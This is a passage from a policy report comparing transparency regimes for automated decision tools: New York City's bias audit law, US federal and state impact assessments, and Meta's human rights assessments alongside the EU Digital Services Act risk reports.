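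The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counted as a new violation. But a bad audit result doesn't itself violate this law. DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The retailer could post figures showing that its software advances women half as often as men and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant could use the figures as evidence in a separate complaint.

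### Calculating an impact ratio

The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups advance. If 400 men and 400 women apply to the retailer, and the software advances 200 of the men and 168 of the women, the selection rates are 50 per cent and 42 per cent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is 42 ÷ 50, or 0.84.

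US regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of hiring discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. They don't have to test for bias by age or disability.

Comparing applicants by sex and race together can reveal gaps that comparing them by either alone would miss. The city's rule includes a hypothetical audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women. However, the second figure is based on only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored well, so three more good scores would have doubled it.

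When a tool only produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss bias in whom the employer considers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the rate men do.

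### What missing and pooled data can hide

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. The city doesn't allow auditors to guess the missing details or infer them with software, which avoids misclassifying applicants but leaves gaps in the data.

Suppose another 50 men and 50 women applied to the retailer without stating their sex, and 25 of the men and 10 of the women advanced. The true selection rates would then be 225 out of 450 for men and 178 out of 450 for women. The impact ratio would be 0.79 instead of 0.84, just below the warning level.

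In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculate the furthest that missing data could move an impact ratio. They assume that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, and that either none or all of them advanced. For the retailer, this would put the selection rate for women between 168 out of 500 and 268 out of 500. The rate for men was 50 per cent, so the impact ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.07.

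Auditors can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling helps small employers, which may have too little data to analyse, but it can hide a problem at one company. In the table below, the retailer has a worse record than before, and the auditor combines its data with a larger company's.

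| Data | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Larger company | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 920 of 2,000 (46%) | 0.92 |

The retailer could post the bottom row, and its applicants would have no way to work out the top one.

Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. One company might advance 60 per cent of its applicants and another 20 per cent, with men and women having equal chances at each. If most women apply to the second company and most men to the first, the combined figures will show women advancing much less often than men.

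### How many employers posted anything

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3 per cent. In an earlier search, reported in *NYC AI Audit Law*, the trade journalist Fleischer-Black found published results from five companies.

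These numbers are low for a city with so many large employers, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. The students may have found nothing from an employer for several reasons, only some of which are breaches. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look, or emailed its notices to applicants. It may also have never heard of the law, or have chosen to keep its results private.

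An outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't posted an audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it, because coverage depends on how the employer makes its decisions. In the earlier example, an applicant would have to know whether the retailer gave the software score 40 per cent of the weight or 30. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": the public can confirm that some employers complied but can't show that any of the others broke the law. They expect other transparency laws to have the same problem.

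A New York employer that decides its hiring tool is not covered by the law doesn't have to tell anyone or write down why, whereas the EU AI Act requires a provider that decides its system is not high-risk to register the system and name the exemption it relies on. If each large employer had published a short statement listing its hiring software and explaining why any of it was not covered, the students' results would have been much easier to interpret.

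### Why employers may prefer not to post

Employers have good financial reasons to interpret the law narrowly. *Null Compliance* calculates that an employer that ignored it for a whole year would face a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500, or $1,500 a day. The law doesn't specify whether the city can count violations by tool, job or applicant, so the real maximum could be higher. But a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio could help someone bring one. Federal regulators have not promised to protect employers that publish audits to comply with a local law.

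Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. That would lawfully reduce the number of audits, but it doesn't necessarily help applicants, since nobody has to publish figures on bias among human recruiters.

The city's advice also left employers to decide whether the law covered their tools. In slides for a meeting with the audit industry, DCWP suggested consulting experts on the question. Those experts work for the employer, who avoids an annual audit if they find a reasonable argument that the law doesn't apply.

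Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law let dishonest companies pick favourable figures. Vendors usually hold the software and much of the data, but the law imposes duties only on employers and employment agencies.

### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had posted an audit. An industry report estimates that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, though not all of it would be covered by the city's law.

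The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection of audits and employers posted them in different places and formats. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record for anyone who hadn't saved a copy. The team couldn't find 2024 successors to 12 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those employers may have stopped using the tool, but readers can't tell whether they did.

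In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group advanced less than four-fifths as often as White applicants. The rest had no clear pattern.

The earlier study had found better results, with 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Both findings can be true, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53 per cent. Neither sample is a fair test of hiring software in general, since employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish them.

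The missing data also make the published ratios less reassuring. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and several audits lacked these details for most applicants. On the extreme assumptions described earlier, 70 per cent of the true ratios could have been below 0.8, though the authors accept that this is unlikely. If the people with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, 28 per cent of the ratios could still have been that low.

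Some audits revealed almost nothing about real applicants. The city lets auditors use test data when there isn't enough data from actual use, but it sets no standards for test data. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Results like these could look excellent regardless of how the software treats people.

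Audits that pooled data from several employers were also hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the team thought these audits likely included results from the same calculations. The rules allow pooling, but an applicant reading Pfizer's audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from Pfizer.

The team also couldn't find the date when the employer started using the tool in 86 per cent of the audits, although the law requires it. The type of job was missing from 62 per cent, but the law doesn't require that information. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1 because the auditors hadn't compared every group with the most successful one. Under the city's definition, the ratio can't exceed 1.

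Some companies nevertheless described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version doesn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditing firm gave tools a "pass" even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The team found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool.

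Even so, outsiders found out things employers would probably not have volunteered. They learned which companies used which vendors' tools, that racial gaps were common even among employers willing to publish, and that several large companies might be relying on the same test. Researchers put the results into a public dataset, so others can compare new audits with old ones.

Job seekers got much less from the law. *New Research*, an account of the 2024 study by Consumer Reports, which helped run it, concludes that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. An applicant who did find an audit would learn how a group had fared, perhaps at other companies, and would usually have to accept the software or give up on the job.

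### The state's review of the city

The city agency was not well prepared to enforce the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the work. She promised an "education-first approach" and noted that there had been few complaints (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

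In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement ineffective. The city agency that enforces the law had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

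*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the review. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's. They report that the 17 problems concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. These were possible breaches, which the city would have had to investigate to confirm.

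The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. These lists gave officials a place to start, which is one of the benefits that supporters of publication hope for. But every company in the sample had posted an audit, so the 17 problems can't show how often companies ignore the law altogether. To look beyond the lists, the Comptroller's staff searched recent federal employment discrimination cases and Federal Trade Commission complaints for companies that sold or used hiring tools the law might cover. Timko and Schmidt report that the city agency did not routinely follow up leads of this kind.

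The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. These failures could explain part of the shortage of complaints. Another likely reason is that the agency asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which is almost impossible for an applicant who never received a notice.

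In its reply, the agency argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because the agency had hardly looked for evidence and most test complaints were misdirected. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office, whose help it had barely used. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or commit to investigating all the problems the Comptroller had identified.

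### Enforcement in 2026

The agency became much more aggressive in January 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and Sam Levine became commissioner. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn's review of the first few months, describes a lawsuit against a food delivery company and a judgment against an employment agency with more than $2.2 million in penalties, but no cases brought under Local Law 144.

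The agency may now pay more attention to hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advised companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The agency also has more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. Even so, no penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have been publicised.

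New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study and public report on how these tools affect employees. A Connecticut law based partly on New York's bias audit law takes effect in October 2027. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it requires employers to notify applicants but does not require bias audits. Applicants will learn the tool's name and the kinds of personal data it uses, but not its selection rates.

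More staff will help New York catch missing dates and badly designed audits, which anyone can find online. Employers that have posted nothing are harder to check, because the agency would have to ask them which tools they use and how much weight they give the results to find out whether they are breaking the law. The agency told the Comptroller that it would make more use of interviews and software demonstrations, but so far it has not agreed to seek out employers that nobody has complained about.

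## United States: public inventories for agencies, confidential assessments for companies

New York City requires employers to publish test results. Colorado and California instead asked private companies to write assessments that state officials could demand but the public could not see. Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but they can keep the impact assessments for the riskiest uses internal.

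| Deployer | Must it write an assessment? | What officials outside the organisation receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency with a high-impact use | Yes | The inventory, reports of waivers, and proof of compliance on request | An inventory entry and summaries of any waivers |
| Company under Colorado's 2024 law (never in force) | Yes, every year | The assessment, if the attorney general asked for it | A general statement on the company's website |
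| Company under Colorado's 2026 law | No | Nothing as a matter of course | A notice that the company uses an automated tool |
| Company under California's rules | Yes | A yearly form, and the assessment on request | A notice before the company uses the tool |

### What federal agencies write and what they publish

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, even if a person also reviews the decision. An agency must complete an impact assessment before it starts using AI in this way.

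The agency must compare the system's expected benefits with its existing process, a comparison the EU does not require in a FRIA. It must also describe the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then checks the assessment for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. If a system doesn't meet the minimum safeguards, the agency must stop using it.

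These requirements are sensible, but the reviewer works for the same agency, and OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessments. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person who lost a benefit probably couldn't sue just because the agency had skipped the assessment.

The inventory has a firmer basis, because Congress required it in the Advancing American AI Act. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 28 January 2026 to post the latest edition as a spreadsheet on their websites. The inventory covers systems that are in development, being piloted, in use or recently retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies can report 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents or sorting emails, as a simple list. This keeps the inventory from filling up with office software the way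 Canada's register did.

For a high-impact system in full use, the agency fills in nine extra fields. Eight are multiple-choice questions or checklists, covering such things as whether the agency has completed an impact assessment, whether anyone has reviewed the system independently, and whether people can appeal. The agency answers in its own words in only one field, which covers the system's potential impacts and how the agency identified them.

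If a federal agency used the fraud score from the earlier example, a journalist could learn from the inventory that an assessment existed, and might read that some eligible households could face unnecessary checks. The agency would not have to mention the 600 innocent households or say which groups it had compared. The journalist could request the assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency might refuse to release it.

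OMB's rules allow less secrecy than British practice. The UK welfare department withheld even the version number of its fraud model. A US agency may withhold only what the law or government-wide policy protects, and must publish the remaining fields. It can't withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a breach of the law. But each agency applies these rules to itself, and readers can't see what it has removed.

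### Waivers and exemptions

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum safeguards for a particular system, including the impact assessment. The officer must conclude in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid.

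Agencies had to post a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it by 3 April 2026. Even where the system is secret, the agency must publish how many uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. This duty also applies to the Defense Department, although it doesn't have to publish an inventory.

OMB also lists types of use that it presumes to be high-impact. If an agency decides that one of its systems on that list is not high-impact, it must document the decision and, where the law allows, publish a summary. New York's bias audit law has no such requirement for employers. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt from OMB's safeguards, and the agency must record the officer's approval but does not have to publish it.

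### What reviewers have found

Recent reviews suggest that agencies don't follow these rules consistently. In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. Gaps in their inventory entries matter more than most because these agencies can detain and deport people.

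Two inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, reported problems in September 2026. The Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). If the agency wrongly classifies a high-impact use as ordinary, the use needs no impact assessment and its inventory entry lacks the nine extra fields. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS did not consistently track how it checked data quality in high-impact models. Each review covers a single agency, so they don't show how complete the inventories are across the government.

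Official advice can also narrow the high-impact category. In August 2026 the federal Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice could use such AI without assessing its impact, even though it may influence who gets a government job.

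Agencies and vendors also struggled to tell at what stage of a purchase they should assess the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The AI Now proposal would have settled this by requiring the assessment before the contract.

### Colorado's 2024 law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required private companies that used high-risk AI for decisions such as hiring or lending to write an impact assessment for each system before using it, at least annually after that, and within 90 days of any substantial change.

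The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. It would not have had to cover other harms. A lender whose software wrongly rejected thousands of people, but at the same rate in every group, could have written an assessment that identified no harm.

The attorney general could have demanded an assessment and given the company 90 days to produce it. The law exempted these documents from Colorado's open records law. It also let companies mark trade secrets, and they could hand over legally privileged material without losing the privilege. A company that discovered its system had discriminated would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

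The public would have seen only a website statement on the types of high-risk system the company used, how it managed the risk of discrimination, and what information it collected. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could have skipped their own assessment if they met certain conditions, one of which was to give consumers any comparable assessment that the software's developer had supplied. This exception was odd because it might have let a small firm's customers read a full assessment when a large bank's customers could not.

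Companies never had to comply with the Colorado law. *Senate Bill 25B-004* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025) moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The law then faced a federal lawsuit, and on 27 April 2026 a court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May.

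### What Colorado will require instead

The replacement passed the state senate by 34 votes to 1 and the house by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

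The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to notify people when they use an automated tool in decisions on matters like jobs, housing, loans and insurance, but it does not require impact assessments. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for the tool's name and developer and the kinds of data it used, correct factual errors, and request a human review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not default to the tool's output.

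Colorado's new law covers a wider range of tools than New York's bias audit law. It applies if the tool's output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, so a retailer that gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight would probably be covered. But the law excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so a score like the one in the welfare example might not be covered.

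The main argument for the change is cost. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, counts the risk management programmes and yearly assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. Supporters could also argue that a rejected applicant benefits more from an explanation and a review of the decision than from an assessment kept in the company's files.

The second argument is weaker than it sounds because the 2024 law already gave people most of these rights. It required companies to state the main reasons for an adverse decision, let people correct their data, and generally offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The new law requires human review only where it is "commercially reasonable". People gain the right to learn the tool's name and developer, but lose the website statement and the assessment.

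Critics have a stronger argument about patterns across applicants. A woman rejected by a lender can ask for a human review of her case, but she can't see whether the software rejects women more often than men. The old law would have required the lender to look for such risks every year. That check is now optional, although existing discrimination law still applies to what the software does.

### California's confidential assessments

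California kept the requirement for assessments. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The rules cover companies that use people's data, whereas another California law, SB 53, covers developers of the most advanced AI models.

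Under the final text from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), a retailer covered by the rules that lets software reject job applicants in California must complete a risk assessment. The assessment must explain how the software reaches its results, what assumptions it makes, and how the retailer uses the output. It must also describe the benefits specifically ("improving our service" is too vague) and identify the harms to applicants' privacy, which can include discrimination and lost income. If the software firm trained its product on personal data, the firm must give the retailer the facts needed for the assessment. Someone with a say in whether to use the software must approve the assessment.

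The retailer must complete the assessment before it starts using the software, or by 31 December 2027 if it was already using the software before the rules took effect. It must then review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that makes the risks materially worse.

The agency receives very little of this. By 1 April 2028, the retailer has to file a form for 2026 and 2027 giving a contact person, the number of assessments it carried out for each type of activity, and the categories of personal data involved. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the retailer did the assessments and that the form is accurate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's announcement, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), calls this "a summary of their risk assessment information", but the form contains no findings.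 The law firm Skadden (2025) more accurately describes it as information about the assessment, but not the assessment itself.

The California Privacy Protection Agency or the state attorney general can demand the full report, which the company must supply within 30 days. Under an earlier draft, companies would have had to tell the agency much more. In explaining its 2024 proposals, the agency wrote that companies would file abridged assessments and have only ten business days to produce a full one.

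The filing rules don't require anyone to publish the forms or the assessments. From January 2027, applicants will instead get a notice before the retailer uses the software on them. The notice must explain the software's purpose, the kinds of data that affect the result, and how to opt out or, in some cases, appeal. The retailer can leave out trade secrets and does not have to say whether it found any bias.

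### Does confidential filing work?

Colorado and California offer no evidence yet on whether companies are franker in confidential filings, as Selbst suggests they may be. No company filed an assessment under Colorado's 2024 law, and California's first forms are not due until 2028.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises companies to structure their California assessments to preserve attorney-client privilege where appropriate, particularly because the agency can demand full reports on 30 days' notice. This is only one firm's advice, and a company could follow it and still write a frank account of the facts. But it shows why keeping assessments from the public may not be enough to make them frank: companies also have reason to be careful with a regulator that can take them to court.

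Trade secrets don't justify withholding an entire impact assessment. Federal agencies must publish inventory entries with only the protected details removed, and companies could publish summaries of their assessments that leave out trade secrets.

The best argument for confidential filing is that officials can ask questions and inspect records that outsiders never see. For example, the federal tax inspector general found out how the tax authority tracked its data checks, which readers of the public inventory could not have discovered. But the inspector general did not run the systems, had the job of looking for problems, and published the findings. A regulator that only files the forms it receives offers none of these advantages.

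Staffing limits how many assessments a regulator can examine. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the 2026 law in its first financial year, assuming that the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, or about 100 working days a year. The law gives the department no assessments to read. If it did, and each took a day to read and check, that employee could examine about 100 a year, with no time left for complaints or court cases, though existing staff could help.

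Enforcement also depends on whether Colorado's attorney general chooses to act, because only that office can enforce the new law's disclosure duties and consumer rights. Until 2030, it must normally give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The penalty could be substantial, since the Colorado General Assembly's (2024) fiscal note on the 2024 law gives a maximum of $20,000 per violation of the state's consumer protection act, which also applies to the new law.

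Publication partly made up for weak enforcement in New York, because the State Comptroller's staff could recheck the posted bias audits and find possible violations that the city had missed. In California, the attorney general could similarly recheck the privacy agency's work, but researchers and journalists could not.

Once the notices appear in 2027, researchers could still help a little by using them to list the employers that use automated tools. They could send the list to the agency, which could check whether each employer had reported an assessment. The researchers would have no way to find out whether the agency checked.

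## Large online platforms: Meta's voluntary assessments and the EU's compulsory risk reports

Unlike California, which lets companies keep their risk assessments from the public, the European Union requires the largest online platforms to publish theirs. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to choose which human rights assessments to commission and how much of each to release. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required it to assess the risks of its European services every year, pay for an independent audit and publish both reports.

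### The Myanmar and India assessments

In 2018, United Nations investigators were examining Facebook's part in the atrocities against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in the country. BSR worked from May to September, and Facebook (2018) released the findings on 5 November. BSR's 60-page *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that Facebook paid for the work but that BSR kept editorial control.

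BSR described actual and potential harms and recommended ways to reduce them. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the report "anodyne" and contrasts it with the UN investigation. Critics could read the report and dispute BSR's reasoning, but they could not make Facebook follow the recommendations.

The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, released far less about India. In late 2019 it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to study its effect on human rights there, and the firm interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, according to the digital rights group Access Now. More than two years later, rights groups were still asking for the report. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) mentions press reports of concerns that the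 company was narrowing the study by raising technical objections and demanding more data.

In July 2022, Meta published a four-page summary it had written itself. The summary mentioned Foley Hoag's recommendations without disclosing them, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also left open the most contentious question, whether Facebook had gone easy on hateful posts to stay on good terms with India's ruling party. The summary, quoted by TIME, states that the lawyers "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". Outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers chose to leave this out or Meta wanted them to.

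A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company had to consider "legitimate security concerns" and did not agree with every finding. Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish anything more.

The security concern is plausible, since a frank report could expose Meta's Indian staff to reprisals. Access Now acknowledges that such assessments can reveal conduct that puts staff at risk, but wants Meta to release the findings anyway and explain the danger in more detail. *Meta*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, suggests publishing the report with the sensitive passages removed. This is the better answer, because Meta could have blacked out names and places, and it seems unlikely that all of the recommendations would have been dangerous to print.

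### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and supervises them itself. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that nearly half of the companies running these services are not American.

A designated company must assess its "systemic risks" once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and users' health. The company must examine how its own systems contribute, including its advertising, content moderation and the recommender systems that pick what each user sees. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

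The company then chooses and pays an auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act, which creates the same conflict of interest that New York's bias auditors have. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company must write a further report in which it either adopts the auditor's recommendations or explains why it won't.

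The company must publish all these documents within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential business information and details that would endanger security or harm users, but it must give the Commission and the national regulator the full version, with reasons for each cut. Outsiders can therefore read the assessment itself, whereas a bank's FRIA under the AI Act will go only to a regulator.

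Researchers can also apply for a platform's internal data to study these risks. A national regulator vets the researchers, and the platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens security or trade secrets. If a company breaks the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

| | Myanmar, 2018 | India, 2022 | Facebook's EU risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
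| Who wrote the assessment? | BSR, hired by Facebook | Foley Hoag, hired by Facebook | Meta |
| What did the public get? | A 60-page report | A four-page summary by Meta | A report of over 100 pages, less any redactions, and an audit |
| Who outside could penalise a poor one? | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission |

The compulsory system is weaker in one respect, because Meta writes its DSA reports itself and an auditor later checks whether it has followed the rules. Facebook paid BSR and Foley Hoag for the voluntary assessments, but they were outsiders who did their own interviews.

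The public also gets the reports late. Companies did their first assessments in 2023, but 19 of the 25 services then on the list first published reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024). By then, a feature that worried a company in 2023 might have been running for more than a year.

### What the published reports contain

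Companies published a second round in November 2025 and a third at the end of 2026. The most detailed review, ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), covers the assessments that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube made from 2023 to 2025 and focuses on fundamental rights.

ECNL found that the later reports were better organised but no more informative. In the first year, most had no section on fundamental rights. By the third, every service except YouTube had one, though none covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without explaining how severe or likely it considered the harm to each right. X sorted risks into three tiers but did not disclose its criteria for doing so. No platform seriously assessed how its own collection of personal data affects privacy, and YouTube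 mainly discussed whether other companies could obtain the data.

Meta used almost the same sentence in its 2025 reports on Facebook and Instagram to list the ways content moderation can go wrong, such as removing posts that break no rule. ECNL could not find in either report how often this had happened. In the Facebook report, Meta also referred readers to its wider human rights work without summarising the findings.

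The companies gave some numbers, but these often could not support their claims. TikTok cited how much content it removed before anyone complained. Without an estimate of how much illegal content it missed, that figure could mean that TikTok's moderation is good or that the platform has a lot of illegal content. X reported that users appealed against about 2 per cent of the labels it puts on posts to restrict their reach, and that it reversed 1 per cent of those decisions. X concluded that the labels were about 99 per cent accurate. But nobody had rechecked the other 98 per cent of labelled posts, and the calculation leaves out harmful posts that X never labelled.

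ECNL's comparison of TikTok's appeals data with its reported accuracy also needs some care. In the first half of 2025, users complained about more than 3 million moderation decisions and TikTok restored about 1.3 million items, or 43 per cent, but it reports that its automated moderation is over 98 per cent accurate. Both figures could be right, because people mainly appeal decisions they think are wrong. If software removed 100 million items with 98 per cent accuracy, it would still make 2 million mistakes. ECNL also fairly criticises TikTok for not discussing the gap in its risk report. Rechecking a random sample of removals would show the actual error rate.

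Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that companies in the first round largely neglected how the design of their platforms creates risk. Liberties and EPD, two European groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, compared the first two published rounds on elections and public debate, and Arning's summary of the comparison reports no relevant progress. The reviewers' agreement is not quite independent confirmation, because most of them campaign for stricter enforcement. ECNL also belongs to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, which produced another critical study, *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). However, ECNL gives page numbers for its examples, so readers can check them.

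Few people read documents this long. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". They present a public library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and audits and cite the relevant pages. The library could help a small campaign group without time to read thousands of pages, but it can't supply figures the companies left out. Regulators may not have read closely enough either. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published an overview of common risks in 2025. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and use more outside research.

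### How often auditors disagreed with the companies

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the audit opinions in the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors that platforms pay.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations with a positive opinion | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations with a positive opinion and comments | 17% | 15% |
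| Obligations with a negative opinion | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative opinion overall | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |

Most services failed overall because failing one obligation is normally enough to fail the whole audit. In the second round, services most often failed the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to contest the decision. Auditors gave 43 per cent of services a negative opinion on this duty.

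The fall from 11 to 6 per cent may not show progress, because the three percentages for each round add up to 100 and so apparently leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Facebook and Instagram were among the services with the most such obligations. Their auditor gave them no overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open.

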